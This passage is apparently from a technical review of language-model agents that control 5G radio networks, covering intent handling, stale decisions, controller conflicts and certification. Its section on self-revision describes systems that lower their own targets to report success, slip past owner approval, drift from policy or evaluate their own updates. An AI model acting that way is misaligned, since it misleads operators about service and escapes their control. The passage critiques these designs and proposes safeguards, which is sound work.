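In the second test, the throughput intent stayed the same for 190 seconds, but the researchers cut the link's capacity from about 24 to 11.5 Mbit/s between 60 and about 155 seconds. The baseline let the downloads saturate the link. The model added a shaper that capped the downloads at about 11 Mbit/s, so fewer packets waited in the radio buffer and more of the UDP stream got through. By these rounded figures, the cap left 0.5 Mbit/s for a 1 Mbit/s stream, so it probably worked with little margin. The intent must have required less than 11.5 Mbit/s of downloads, or no controller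 could have met it.

The baseline could not adapt, so these results show that adapting helps, but not that it requires a language model. A short rule that capped downloads at the measured capacity minus a reserve for UDP might have done as well on the weakened link. Triolo and colleagues argue that such rules become hard to maintain as the number of targets and combinations grows. To test this, they gave the model five new intents with limits of 180 to 450 ms on delay and 1.5% to 5% on packet loss, and minimum download speeds of 5 to 9.5 Mbit/s. The model used five different pipelines without a special rule for any intent. The ratio reached 0.9 for some intents but varied between intents and between runs. Even the weakened link could have carried the UDP stream and 9.5 Mbit/s of downloads, so the model was never asked for a speed that the link could not deliver.

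The choice of model mattered somewhat. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-8B again averaged about 0.91, while Mistral-7B averaged 0.83 and Gemma3-4B 0.82. Some of the difference may come from how quickly each model responds.

The test used only one device, so the xApp never had to divide capacity between users or handle a phone moving to another cell. The simulated link had two levels of quality, whereas a real signal varies continually and suffers interference. Ten runs under identical conditions show that the result is repeatable on this set-up, but not that it would hold in a busy network. Triolo and colleagues next plan to test several devices with conflicting requirements.

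### Decisions that arrive too late

An intent can change while the model is still working on the previous one. Triolo and colleagues' xApp discards any trigger that arrives during a decision, to avoid redundant calls. They describe no check that the intent is still the same when the model replies. The sequence below is an inference from this design, not a failure they observed. It assumes the xApp calls the model every ten seconds.

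| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The model starts work on the throughput intent |
| 0.5 s | The operator switches to reliability, and the xApp discards the trigger |
| 1.47 s | The model proposes a pipeline for throughput, which passes validation, and the xApp installs it |
| 10 s | The next regular call gives the model the reliability intent |
| 11.47 s | The xApp installs a pipeline for reliability |

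The network would spend 11 seconds without a pipeline for the new intent. Validation can't prevent this, because the late pipeline is permitted and well formed. If the operator changes the intent at a random moment, the chance that the model is running is 1.47 ÷ 10, or about 15%. With a call every five seconds, the chance would be about 29%.

A version check would stop the late pipeline. Every change to the intent, including a suspension or deletion, would raise its version number. The xApp would record the number when it calls the model and compare it again before installing the reply:

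apply = (version at the call = current version) AND (the reply passes validation)

If the numbers differ, the xApp discards the reply and calls the model again with the current intent. The comparison and the installation have to happen as a single step, or the intent could change between them. The same check would work for targets that the system revises itself.

The xApp also has to record any trigger that arrives while the model is busy. It needs to keep only one, since only the latest intent matters. In the example, the model would start again at 1.47 seconds and the right pipeline would be in place at 2.94 seconds, 2.4 seconds after the change instead of 11. Cancelling the first call as soon as the intent changed would save about another second.

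A strict version check can also block every decision. If the intent changes more than once every 1.47 seconds, each reply is out of date when it arrives and the xApp never installs anything. The operator could limit how often an intent may change, or the xApp could test whether a late reply satisfies the new intent. For example, if the model has allotted 16 Mbit/s to meet a minimum of 12, the same setting meets a new minimum of 15.

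The version number doesn't show whether the network itself has changed. If the link weakens from 24 to 11.5 Mbit/s while the model is working, the measurements in the prompt become outdated even though the intent is still current. The xApp also needs an age limit on those measurements, like the one some designs set for a digital twin's updates. A policy change is easier to handle, because a gate that reads the current rules at execution will block a late action that they no longer permit.

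Reports can be out of date as well. The intent attributes in TS 28.312 don't include a version number. A report identifies the intent and can give the speed achieved, but it doesn't repeat the target that the handler compared it with. Suppose the handler reports "fulfilled" for a minimum of 12 Mbit/s just before the owner raises it to 15. If the report arrives after the change, the owner could think the network already meets the new minimum. The report includes the time of its last update, which the owner can compare with the time of the change if the two systems' clocks agree. Adding the intent's version to each report would show which target the handler used.

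## Letting the system revise its own targets and limits

A network can also change its own goals when nobody has issued a new intent. For example, if a cell keeps missing a minimum download speed of 7 Mbit/s, a model might lower the minimum to 6.9 Mbit/s. That could be sensible, because trying to reach a speed that the radio link can't deliver wastes capacity. But the system would also meet its target more often without improving anyone's service.

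### What the system might change

The risk depends on what the system revises:

| What changes | Example | Who should approve it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tunable value | A handover bias goes from 2 to 3 dB | The operator, once, by setting the range | Worse service within the permitted range |
| A target derived from an intent | The minimum speed goes from 7 to 6.9 Mbit/s | The intent's owner, each time or through bounds set in advance | The system succeeds at an easier task than the one it received |
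| A policy | The load limit on neighbouring cells goes from 80% to 85% | Whoever is responsible for the policy | Every intent loses the same protection |
| The model | The agent retrains on last month's data | The engineers who test agents before use | Earlier test results no longer describe the agent |

A1GENT's tuner makes only changes of the first kind. *Agentic AI-RAN* is harder to classify. Its gate's thresholds for predicted risk and uncertainty become stricter when resources run short or the network's behaviour shifts, and they relax as conditions settle. If they can relax beyond the operator's original values, the system is rewriting a policy; otherwise, it can only be more cautious than the operator asked. However, a stricter gate may hold back a repair during an outage.

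### From an intent to a revisable target

*From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) describes an Ericsson system that revises its own targets. An interpreter built on language models turns the intent into a template and later revises that template. An optimiser adjusts the controller about once a second to suit the template, and the controller decides in under a millisecond how to send each packet.

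The template contains an objective, a list of constraints and a record of who created or changed it. One test intent is to maximise a cell's throughput and give streaming users at least 7 Mbit/s "whenever possible". Maximising throughput becomes the objective, and the 7 Mbit/s minimum becomes a constraint.

The translator is Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that Demirel and colleagues trained on 90,000 synthetic examples (30,000 templates, each with three differently worded requests). They tested it on 1,000 other examples:

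| Share of templates with | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A valid format | 100% | 100% |
| The right objective | 45% | 100% |
| The right constraints | 21.5% | 98% |
| Everything right | 11.3% | 98% |

Scoring required an exact match, and the untrained model often chose a plausible measure that wasn't the expected one, so part of the gain comes from learning the template's conventions. Half of the 20 remaining errors involved scope, such as whether a limit applies to each user or to the whole cell. The distinction can matter a great deal, because a cell can average 7 Mbit/s while some of its users get almost nothing.

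The controller handles link adaptation, the choice of how densely to pack data into each transmission. Dense packing is faster over a good signal, but more transmissions fail and the base station has to repeat them. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance between speed and reliability. Almost every transmission succeeds near 0, but speeds are low, while about 60% fail at 1. In one test with streaming users, throughput peaked at a weight of about 0.34. A single trained model works at every weight, so the optimiser can change the controller's behaviour without retraining it. The optimiser tries different weights, builds a statistical model of their effects and looks for the ones that best satisfy the template.

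When no weight satisfies it, the interpreter revises the target:

1. A monitor keeps the last 12 readings and raises an alert when more than 55% miss the target, which means at least seven. The alert ends when the share falls below 45%.
2. A second copy of Qwen, without the extra training, reads a summary and answers "increase", "decrease" or "no change". It has to give a reason that cites the figures.
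3. Ordinary software works out the size of the change. It allows at most 0.08 Mbit/s per change and 0.40 in total, imposes a wait between changes, and keeps the target between 5 and 9 Mbit/s.
4. The software writes the new target into the template and logs the old one, and the optimiser starts working towards the new one.

In the published example, speeds average 6.92 Mbit/s and 60% of readings miss the target of 7 Mbit/s. The model outputs "decrease", and the target becomes 6.92 Mbit/s. Because the model picks only a direction, it can't set an arbitrary target such as 0.7 Mbit/s.

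The formula for the size of a cut is more worrying:

cut = gain × max(0, target − average − deadband)

With the published gain of 1 and deadband of 0.05, any cut would set the new target at the current average plus 0.05 if there were no caps. The target therefore follows performance down, and only the caps and the floor stop it from settling near the network's current performance. By this formula, the example's cut should be 0.03, so the example probably uses other settings.

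### Results in the simulated network

*Agentic AI for Intent Management and Control in Autonomous Communication Networks* (Demirel, Wang and Soldati, 2026) gives fuller figures for the same design. The intent was to maximise throughput, serve broadband users as well as possible and guarantee 99.99% reliability for critical traffic. In 100 simulation runs, the system was compared with two learned controllers that each pursue a fixed goal, and with standard 5G link adaptation, which aims for a fixed rate of failed transmissions.

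| Controller | Failed transmissions, critical traffic (median) | Streaming speed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Ericsson's system | 0.39% | 23.2 Mbit/s |
| Learned, trained for throughput | 12.86% | 23.0 Mbit/s |
| Learned, trained for reliability | 6.29% | 21.8 Mbit/s |
| Standard 5G, 1% failure target | 0.91% | 13.4 Mbit/s |
| Standard 5G, 10% failure target | 9.36% | 19.4 Mbit/s |

An operator with standard 5G would use the 1% setting for critical traffic and the 10% setting for streaming. The fairest comparison is therefore between the system's 0.39% failure rate and 0.91% for standard 5G, and between its speed of 23.2 Mbit/s and 19.4 Mbit/s. These clear gains come from the optimiser and the controller, since no lasting violation triggered a revision. In the two-minute run in *From Intents to Actions*, reliability was above 99.99% for 94% of the time, so the system missed its guarantee for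 about seven seconds.

The experiments with the 7 Mbit/s intent did test revision. Compared with a rigid minimum, a revisable one raised the cell's throughput by 4.79% in *From Intents to Actions* and by 7.0% in the later article. A rigid minimum makes the base station spend capacity on users whose signals are too poor to reach 7 Mbit/s. Lowering it frees some of that capacity for users with better signals. Neither percentage measures the effect on users whose minimum was lowered.

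### The same intent or an easier one

The words "whenever possible" allow the network to miss 7 Mbit/s, and the intent's main objective is throughput. Lowering the minimum therefore serves this intent while the network cannot reach 7 Mbit/s. But the reliability intent requires a guarantee. Demirel and colleagues suggest that the interpreter could relax the 99.99% target too if poor signals persisted, which would replace the operator's intent with an easier one.

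Even when a weak signal justifies lowering the target, the target would usually stay low after the signal recovers, although the network could meet the original again. The published algorithm consults the model only during an alert, and it can raise the target only if the average speed is already above it. Those conditions rarely hold together, because an alert means that many readings are below the target.

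The system's own statistics may hide this, just as looser policies lowered the violation count in Haikal and colleagues' honeynet data. Suppose seven of the last 12 readings are 6.5 Mbit/s and five are 7.5. With a target of 7, 58% of readings are violations, but lowering the target to 6.4 brings that to zero without changing anyone's speed. Demirel and colleagues propose the reduction in violations as one performance measure, so operators should also count violations against the original target. Otherwise a handler could report an intent as "fulfilled" when its owner would call it "degraded".

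In the later article, Demirel and colleagues tighten the rules by allowing revision only within the authority and bounds given in the intent. A template can specify which targets a lower-level system may change, under what conditions and how far. The principle is right, but their example shows how easily an implementation could defeat it. There, the minimum has fallen to 4.25 Mbit/s, 39% below the original. The template lists the same network function as both the owner of the intent and the author of the revision, so a check that the owner had approved the change would pass automatically. The template should instead name whoever issued the original intent as the owner.

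A simpler remedy might be to state the 7 Mbit/s figure as a preference from the start, so that it stays in place even when the network misses it.

### When small steps add up

A limit on each step doesn't limit the total. If a system changes a value by a fraction r at every step, after n steps it is

new value = original value × (1 + r)ⁿ

An increase of 1% a minute multiplies a value by 1.01⁶⁰, or about 1.82, in an hour. A load limit that started at 50% would reach 91%. A cut of 1% a minute would lower a minimum speed from 7 to 3.8 Mbit/s over the same hour. Every step would pass a check that compares the new value only with the previous one.

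A budget for the total change is better, but the operator has to know when it resets. In its settings, *From Intents to Actions* describes the 0.40 Mbit/s budget as a lifetime allowance, which would stop the target at 6.60 Mbit/s. But its algorithm resets the budget whenever a new alert starts, so five alerts could lower the target from 7.00 to its floor of 5.00 Mbit/s, a cut of 29%, in 25 steps of 0.08.

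Three further limits would help:

- **An absolute bound** measures the distance from the original value, not the previous one. With a tolerance of 10%, a 7 Mbit/s minimum could never fall below 6.3.
- **An expiry time** restores the original value after, say, 30 minutes. It has to restore the original, because going back to the value before the last change would keep all the earlier cuts. The system must not be able to renew its own extension.
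- **A comparison with the original intent** shows how often and how far the network falls short of what the owner asked for. Without it, a target could return to 7 every half hour, fall to 6.3 again minutes later and never attract anyone's attention.

Absolute bounds matter most for safety, since they work even if nobody reads the reports. The comparison is more useful for deciding what to do next. For example, a cell that needs a lower target every evening probably needs more capacity.

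### Policy drift

An agent can move away from the operator's policies even if nobody edits them. The NGMN Alliance defines policy drift as a slow shift by an agent or the network away from a desired state, and recommends anomaly detection to find it. Suppose a policy requires an agent to avoid loading neighbouring cells above 70% except in emergencies. The agent might treat one busy evening as an emergency, then every evening, then every lunchtime, until it uses the exception routinely.

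Anomaly detection can miss this if it learns what is normal from recent behaviour. An agent that uses the exception 2% more often each week would look normal compared with the week before, but after a year it would use it 2.8 times as often. The detector needs a fixed reference, such as the agent's behaviour when the operator approved it. A hard limit of 80% would also cap the damage, however loosely the agent came to interpret "emergency".

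### Certifying an agent that learns

The NGMN Alliance points out that a certified agent may no longer pass certification after it has learned and adapted. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) explains why by distinguishing whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the current agent. A test of version 17 of an agent stays valid after the agent becomes version 18, because the test was genuine and hasn't expired, but it may not apply to version 18.

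The paper gives an operator three options after such a change. The operator can restrict the agent to a sandbox, to making recommendations or to approved actions until it passes new tests. It can also keep only the permissions whose supporting evidence still applies, or keep all permissions if the original tests explicitly covered this kind of change. Keeping some permissions makes sense when the agent has changed one separate component, such as its procedure for putting cells to sleep. It is hard to justify after retraining, because new weights can alter any of the model's behaviour.

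Operators have three broad ways to manage learning:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Test results keep describing the model | The network changes and the model doesn't |
| Periodic recertification | The model can improve, with regular tests | Untested versions may run between tests |
| Monitored continuous learning | Fastest adaptation | Monitoring finds harm only after it has started |

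An agent can change in lasting ways without any update to its weights. *SEABench* (2026) describes agents that do this by revising their memory, reusable skills and controller files. A network agent might save a note that a certain cell never reaches 7 Mbit/s and that 5 Mbit/s is good enough. This would lower its target without any of Ericsson's caps applying to the change. An operator that wants a frozen agent has to freeze or check these files as well as the weights.

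With periodic recertification, the difficulty is choosing the interval. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), which deals with the terms that agents share, warns that stale certificates give false confidence and ties the interval to how often models change. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that an agent's certified score should shrink with time, together with random audits:

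current score = certified score × e^(−λt)

If λ is 0.01 per day, a score of 0.90 falls below a pass mark of 0.75 after about 18 days. Retesting an agent after each update is safer, because days are a poor measure of how much it has changed. In 18 days, an agent that retrains every night would go through 18 versions, while one that never retrains would still be on its first.

Frequent testing can be slow, though. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, an agent needs about 380 tests without a failure, by the Wilson interval used earlier. At Aether's six minutes per change, the tests would take 38 hours, too long for an agent that retrains nightly unless many tests run in parallel.

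Zhang and colleagues propose matching the tests to the component that changed. Tests of a retrained model should include altered topologies, traffic and faults, as well as the cases it passed before. After a change to a workflow or policy rule, tests should confirm that existing procedures still work and that the system still blocks unsafe proposals. If an update fails, the system should operate with less autonomy until engineers have corrected and retested the update.

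Continuous learning has the weakest evidence behind it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves. Safety fell in every model, and the losses accumulated with each round. These were general models, not network controllers, but a monitor that compares each version only with the previous one would have trouble detecting a similar cumulative decline in a network agent.

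According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), learning after deployment may count as a "substantial modification" under the EU's AI Act, which can mean that a high-risk system needs a new assessment.

For most operators, the best compromise is probably to let a copy of the model learn away from the live network. Engineers can then freeze the copy, test it and replace the old version with it. The network adapts more slowly than with continuous learning, but no untested version controls it.

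### Speed and the operator's authority

The main argument for self-revision is that conditions change faster than people can respond. *From Agentification to Self-Evolving Agentic AI for Wireless Networks* (2025) argues that waiting for people to update an agent slows adaptation and risks long periods of poor performance. Its example is a simulated base station that serves drones and switches from fixed to movable antennas. A team of GPT-4o agents collects data, chooses a type of model, trains, evaluates and deploys it, and monitors the result. The switch raised the antenna gain from 8.1 to 11.1 dB, roughly doubling the signal power. When the drones later moved, the gain fell 8% below what fixed antennas would have achieved, and the agents started the cycle again.

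New antennas take months to plan, so engineers would have time to test their software. The moving drones are a better argument for automatic changes, because nobody can approve a new setting each time a drone turns. But the agent that evaluates the new model uses the same language model as the other agents, with a different prompt, and the design requires no outside approval. The base station could instead return to its fixed antenna positions as soon as they perform better than the current model, and use them until a new model has passed independent tests.

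An operator can often get this speed without giving up the decision, by writing the exceptions into the intent in advance.

The argument that a model must act quickly is weakest for policies, because they rarely need to change within minutes. Suppose a model can't keep delay under 15 ms because the neighbouring cell has reached its 80% load limit. Raising the limit to 90% would be the easiest solution, but the limit protects the neighbouring cell's users, whom the model's delay target doesn't cover. A model that can change policies can remove any protection that keeps it from meeting its target. The NGMN Alliance wants business priorities, risk tolerance and approval rules to stay under the operator's governance. The model can still draft a policy change for the person responsible to decide on, with evidence such as a list of the useful moves that the 80% limit blocked last month.

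The industry hasn't settled how far a system should be allowed to revise its own targets and limits. The NGMN Alliance's description of Level 5 includes networks that program themselves and create new agents, but it says operators may still want a declarative way to steer them. It also lists self-modification in live networks among the questions still under debate, because such changes complicate verification and control.

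## Conflicts between intents and between control loops

An operator can set sensible limits for every controller and still have a network that works badly, because controllers share radio capacity, power and users. Two actions can each be within limits and harmless alone but cause problems together. For example, one controller might switch off part of a cell's capacity because traffic is low, just as another is about to move users there.

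### Kinds of conflict

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three kinds of conflict between xApps. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration*, use the same classes, and the examples here come from their tests:

| Conflict | What the xApps share | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A setting | One xApp changes a scheduling weight to speed up downloads, and another changes the same weight to reduce delay | Compare the settings that each xApp controls |
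| Indirect | A KPI, which they affect through different settings | One xApp puts access points to sleep to save energy, and another steers phones between cells to raise download speeds | Compare the KPIs that each xApp affects |
| Implicit | Something that neither xApp's description mentions | One xApp limits a phone's speed, and its regular updates erase a different limit set by another xApp | Run them together and measure |

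Li, Wu and colleagues add two kinds of conflict that start with the intents. In a policy conflict, a single running xApp serves two intents and can't satisfy both. In an objective incompatibility, no choice of xApps could satisfy both intents. For example, a phone's download speed can't be 2 Mbit/s and above 3 Mbit/s at the same time.

The remedy depends on the kind of conflict. Using a different xApp may resolve a direct conflict, but only changing one of the intents can resolve an incompatibility between objectives.

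### Two agents and one pool of capacity

Controllers can also conflict repeatedly, each reacting to the other's last change. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) tested this on a running 5G system with a simulated radio link. Two slices shared 51 resource blocks. A latency agent gave the urgent slice two more blocks whenever its delay exceeded 18 ms. An energy agent lowered the cap on total blocks by two whenever less than 72% of the capped capacity was in use.

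The agents can work against each other. A larger quota for the urgent slice can leave more blocks idle, so the energy agent lowers the cap. The lower cap can then shrink both slices' shares, which increases delay and leads the latency agent to request a larger quota. Both agents act every five seconds, but a change takes about seven seconds to show up in their measurements, so they can act again before measuring its effect.

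The researchers then added an arbiter called AURA, ordinary software that checks every proposed change. With q₁ and q₂ as the two quotas and C as the cap, it admits a change only if all of these hold:

- q₁ + q₂ ≤ C ≤ 51, and q₁ is at or above its guaranteed minimum
- nobody has changed the same value in the last eight seconds
- the change is at least one block

If proposals still compete, those that restore a service guarantee come first, then those that improve throughput, then those that save energy. A1GENT instead uses a fixed order that puts energy first.

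| Result, average of five runs | Fixed quotas | Latency agent alone | Both agents | Both agents with AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the cap after the first 40 s | 0 blocks | 0 blocks | 8.4 blocks | 0.4 blocks |
| Urgent slice over its delay limit | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Other slice below its minimum speed | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |

AURA clearly protected the other slice and steadied the cap, but the evidence that the agents destabilised each other is weaker. The other slice did even worse with the latency agent alone, so much of the harm came from that agent's growing quota. The cap could move only when the energy agent was running, and the researchers never ran that agent by itself. The urgent slice missed its limit most of the time in every arrangement because the simulated radio link had noisy delays. Fixed quotas protected the other slice about as well as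 AURA and did better on delay, but saved no energy.

AURA's first rule accounted for 537 of its 548 rejections, and it can also cause a deadlock. Suppose the quotas are 26 and 18 blocks and the cap is 44. The latency agent can't raise its quota because the total would exceed the cap, and the energy agent can't lower the cap below the total of the quotas. Seven of the 51 blocks stay unused even if the urgent slice needs them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest letting an agent propose a larger quota and a higher cap as one change, which AURA could admit.

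### Two intents that need 110 of 100 blocks

Suppose a cell has 100 resource blocks. An accepted intent needs 60 of them, and a new intent needs 50. Either fits alone, unlike the single infeasible intents discussed earlier, but together they are ten blocks over. The operator has four options:

| Option | Existing intent | New intent | Policy that authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 60 blocks | None | Accepted intents keep their guarantees |
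| Priority | 50 blocks | 50 blocks | This kind of new intent may take capacity from this kind of existing one |
| Renegotiation | 60 blocks | 40 blocks, with a lower target | The new intent's owner agrees, or has already stated how far the target may fall |
| Sharing | 60 blocks, except when both are busy | 50 blocks, except when both are busy | Intents may compete for the same capacity if shortages stay below a stated share of the time |

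**Rejection** is the safest default because it breaks no promise, but it leaves 40 blocks unused. The handler should send the new owner the number of available blocks, since a smaller request might fit.

**Priority** suits emergencies. The operator has to set the priority order in advance and make sure existing contracts allow it to take capacity back. This leaves the existing intent ten blocks short, so the handler should report it as degraded.

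**Renegotiation** changes what an owner receives. If each block carries 0.5 Mbit/s, the owner of the new intent would receive 20 Mbit/s instead of the 25 requested. The number of blocks needed also depends on the radio signal. If the signal improves and each block carries 0.625 Mbit/s, 40 blocks are enough for the full 25 Mbit/s, and the conflict disappears.

**Sharing** works best when the two intents are busy at different times. Suppose the existing intent needs 60 blocks for 20% of the time and 40 otherwise, while the new one needs 50 for 20% of the time and 30 otherwise. The total exceeds 100 only when both are at their peak. This happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if the peaks are independent, but 20% of the time if the same crowd causes both. An operator that wrongly assumes independence could therefore promise far more than the cell can deliver.

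*Conflict-Aware Autonomous Resource Orchestration for 5G Edge Slicing* (Prediger, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) combines priority with sharing. A language model reads each intent and gives the affected slices a priority from 1 to 10. Every 30 seconds, ordinary software runs an auction in which the slices bid for capacity, and slices with higher priority can bid more. The winner pays the second-highest bid. Its extra capacity comes first from the unused pool and then from the other slices, which always keep their guaranteed minimums.

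The researchers tested this with police, fire and ambulance slices that shared 35 Mbit/s. Slices whose priority rose got more bandwidth within one auction round. But when an intent about a police chase raised the police slice's priority, the ambulance slice lost 51% of its bandwidth, even though the intent didn't mention ambulances. The fire slice, which already had a high priority, lost almost nothing. Only the guaranteed minimum protects a slice from a side effect like this, so the operator has to set each minimum high enough for the service to work.

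An auction can't solve the original problem if the 60 and 50 blocks are both guaranteed minimums, but with minimums of 45 and 30, it could allocate the remaining 25. Letting a language model set priorities from the wording of a request is also risky, because any owner could call a request an emergency. The operator's policy should state who may claim each priority, and ordinary software should check each claim.

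### The multi-agent rApp study

In their October 2026 study, Li, Wu and colleagues treat admission and the choice of xApps as one problem. The system must decide which new intents to accept and which xApps should serve every intent, old and new. A catalogue of 17 xApps gives 131,071 possible combinations for a single intent, too many to test individually.

Let yᵢ be 1 if the system accepts intent i and 0 if it rejects it. Let bᵢₓ be 1 if xApp x serves intent i. Each intent sets an acceptable range for one or more KPIs, and ηᵢₘ is 1 if the average of KPI m stays within intent i's range during a two-minute test. The problem is then:

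maximise the sum of yᵢ over all new intents, subject to

- yⱼ = 1 for every existing intent j
- bᵢₓ ≤ yᵢ, so a rejected intent gets no xApps
- the sum of bᵢₓ over all xApps ≥ yᵢ, so an accepted intent gets at least one
- ηᵢₘ ≥ yᵢ, so every accepted intent meets all its KPI targets

The first and last conditions protect existing intents. The system may change which xApps serve them, but it can't drop them or accept a final arrangement in which they miss a target. In the 110-block example, it would have to reject the new intent unless different xApps could meet both targets with fewer blocks.

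The system counts all new intents equally, so it would accept two minor requests over one emergency request. Li, Wu and colleagues do not study priorities or negotiation, but they suggest that operators could add mandatory intents to the formula.

#### Agents and ordinary software

Two language-model agents and two deterministic modules work in a loop:

1. **The Reasoning Agent** finds xApps that could serve each new intent and looks for direct and indirect conflicts. It then proposes which intents to accept and which xApps to assign.
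2. **The deployment module** compares the proposal with what is already running, then starts or reassigns only the xApps that need to change.
3. **The supervision module** measures the KPIs and decides whether every accepted intent meets its targets.
4. **The Diagnosis Agent** runs only after a failure. It lists the missed targets and the xApps that may be responsible, names the kind of conflict, and looks for patterns across attempts.

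The Reasoning Agent uses the diagnosis in its next attempt and can make up to ten attempts. If the same target keeps failing with different xApps, the agent rejects the intent. An earlier design, in *Multi-Agentic AI for Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026), used three agents to look for conflicts, choose the xApps and review the result.

The supervision module is an important safeguard because it prevents any language model from judging the success of its own proposal. But the module measures KPIs only after deployment, so an existing intent can miss its targets during a trial. At two minutes per test, ten attempts would take at least 20 minutes. If all ten fail, existing intents return to their previous arrangements, but their users have already had poor service. A digital twin could rule out some bad proposals before they reach the network.

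#### Results against the baselines

The evaluation used ten simulated cases with 300 users. The cases contained 29 new requests, six of which were impossible by design. The language-model versions ran five times per case and the baselines once. The baselines adapt three earlier methods: OREO chooses among service configurations, PACIFISTA uses measured profiles of each xApp, and Causal-SHAP learns which settings affect which KPIs.

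| Method | Cases with every target met, out of 10 | New intents accepted | Attempts per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, full system | 9.0 | 15.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, no diagnosis | 8.4 | 14.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, no guided reasoning steps | 7.2 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 72B, full system | 7.8 | 12.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 72B, no diagnosis | 5.2 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Causal-SHAP | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| PACIFISTA, strict | 6 | 0 | 1 |
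| OREO | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PACIFISTA, lenient | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Li, Wu and colleagues report 28.6% more compliant cases than the best baseline (9.0 against Causal-SHAP's 7) and over 15 times as many accepted intents (15.4 against one). But a system that refused every new intent would have 10 compliant cases, because the existing intents already met their targets. The baselines also had one attempt and no feedback, while the agents had up to ten attempts. A simple program that added one intent at a time and removed any that caused a failure would have been a fairer comparison.

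The comparisons between versions of the system are more informative. GPT-OSS accepted fewer than half as many intents without the guided steps, which make the agents work through the problem in a set order. Diagnosis quadrupled the number Qwen accepted but made little difference for GPT-OSS, where the gap of 1.2 is well within the variation between runs. An operator with a weaker model therefore has more reason to include a diagnosis step.

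#### Conflicts on a live radio

The researchers also tried the system on a real radio cell with two 5G devices and five xApps. In the simplest case, it accepted an intent to limit a device to 2 Mbit/s, and the device's speed fell from 4.6 to 2.1 Mbit/s. It rejected a request for 8 Mbit/s because the cell could deliver only about 5.1 Mbit/s.

In another case, two new intents applied to the same device, one to limit it to 2 Mbit/s and one to guarantee it at least 3 Mbit/s. The system accepted the limit and rejected the guarantee. Its formula rates the opposite choice equally, because either choice accepts one intent. An operator that prefers one of the intents has to supply a priority.

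The implicit conflict arose in a third case, where one xApp was already holding a device at 2 Mbit/s when a new intent specified a cap on how densely the base station packs that device's data. The catalogue showed no overlap in settings or KPIs, so the Reasoning Agent accepted the new intent, but the cap never took effect. The Diagnosis Agent found that both xApps wrote to the same control object and that the speed-limiting xApp's regular updates erased the cap. A different xApp failed in the same way, so the system rejected the intent.

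This protected the existing intent, but the two requests were probably compatible. When the researchers tested the cap alone, it worked and the device still received 2.5 Mbit/s. The problem was how the software wrote its settings, which an engineer could fix. A system that only accepts or rejects intents should therefore pass its diagnosis to someone who can repair the xApps.

In the last case, the system accepted the same kind of cap for the second device, whose speed fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Mbit/s. The system still met every target because no intent protected that device's speed. An operator that wants a minimum speed for all users has to state it as a policy or an intent, or the system will count such a result as a success.

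### The Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework

*Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN* (Bimo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to catch bad requests earlier. A small language model turns the operator's request into structured fields, and a larger one checks them against the conversation and sends errors back for correction. Other software then writes an intent contract, which names the target cell and slice, the required change and the control method. Before the contract takes effect, an rApp uses past measurements to check whether the target is feasible.

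The framework translated 499 of 500 requests correctly (99.8%), compared with 484 (96.8%) for a single model. It took 11.8 seconds to translate a simple request, while the single model took 8.5.

Each contract also links to a baseline policy so that the system can detect conflicts before activation, but the experiments did not test this detection. In one test, an operator asked to reduce slice 1's speed from about 22 to 18 Mbit/s and, two minutes later, to reduce slice 2's from 12 to 6 Mbit/s. The xApp replaced the first policy with the second, so it stopped controlling slice 1 even though the requests did not conflict. Correct translation is useful, but this result doesn't show that the framework can maintain two intents at once.

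### Decisions that record their assumptions

Two decisions can also conflict because one was made before the other changed the network. Belter and Głąbowski would catch this with the recorded assumptions described earlier, an approach they call dependency-aware runtime assurance. They write a decision as

d = (a, α, δ)

where a is the action, α is the set of assumptions behind it, and δ is what it depends on, such as shared equipment or another controller. At time t, the decision is valid if

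Valid(d, t) = State(t) ⊨ α ∧ Dependencies(t) ≈ δ

In words, the current state of the network must satisfy the assumptions, and the dependencies must be unchanged or still within acceptable limits.

In their example, an energy controller wants to switch off a carrier, a band of radio frequencies that a cell uses. With made-up numbers, suppose the cell has two carriers of 100 Mbit/s each and demand is 60. The decision would look like this:

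- **Action:** switch off carrier X.
- **Assumptions:** demand stays below 80 Mbit/s, and no other controller needs carrier X.
- **Dependencies:** carrier X and the controller that plans capacity.

The decision is valid when the energy controller makes it. Before the decision takes effect, the capacity controller predicts that demand will reach 130 Mbit/s and requests more capacity. Neither controller has made a mistake, but the decision's assumptions no longer hold, so the assurance layer checks it again. The layer can accept, modify, delay or reject the action, or roll it back if it has already taken effect. Here, service has priority over energy, so the layer keeps the carrier on at reduced power.

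That modified action needs its own check, because a carrier at lower power may not reach every user. Simplex would instead hand control to a trusted fallback controller. Changing one action is less disruptive than handing over control if the other controllers are working well.

The hardest part is probably listing the assumptions, since a language model's explanations of what its decision depended on are not reliable. Belter and Głąbowski would take the assumptions from the operator's policies, the network's state at the time of the decision, methods that estimate which inputs mattered, and records of when similar decisions went wrong. If the list is incomplete, they would treat a decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. Load and signal quality change constantly, so this rule could keep triggering new checks unless the operator sets tolerances.

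The checks also have to fit into the control loop:

time to decide + time to check + time to apply ≤ time allowed for the loop

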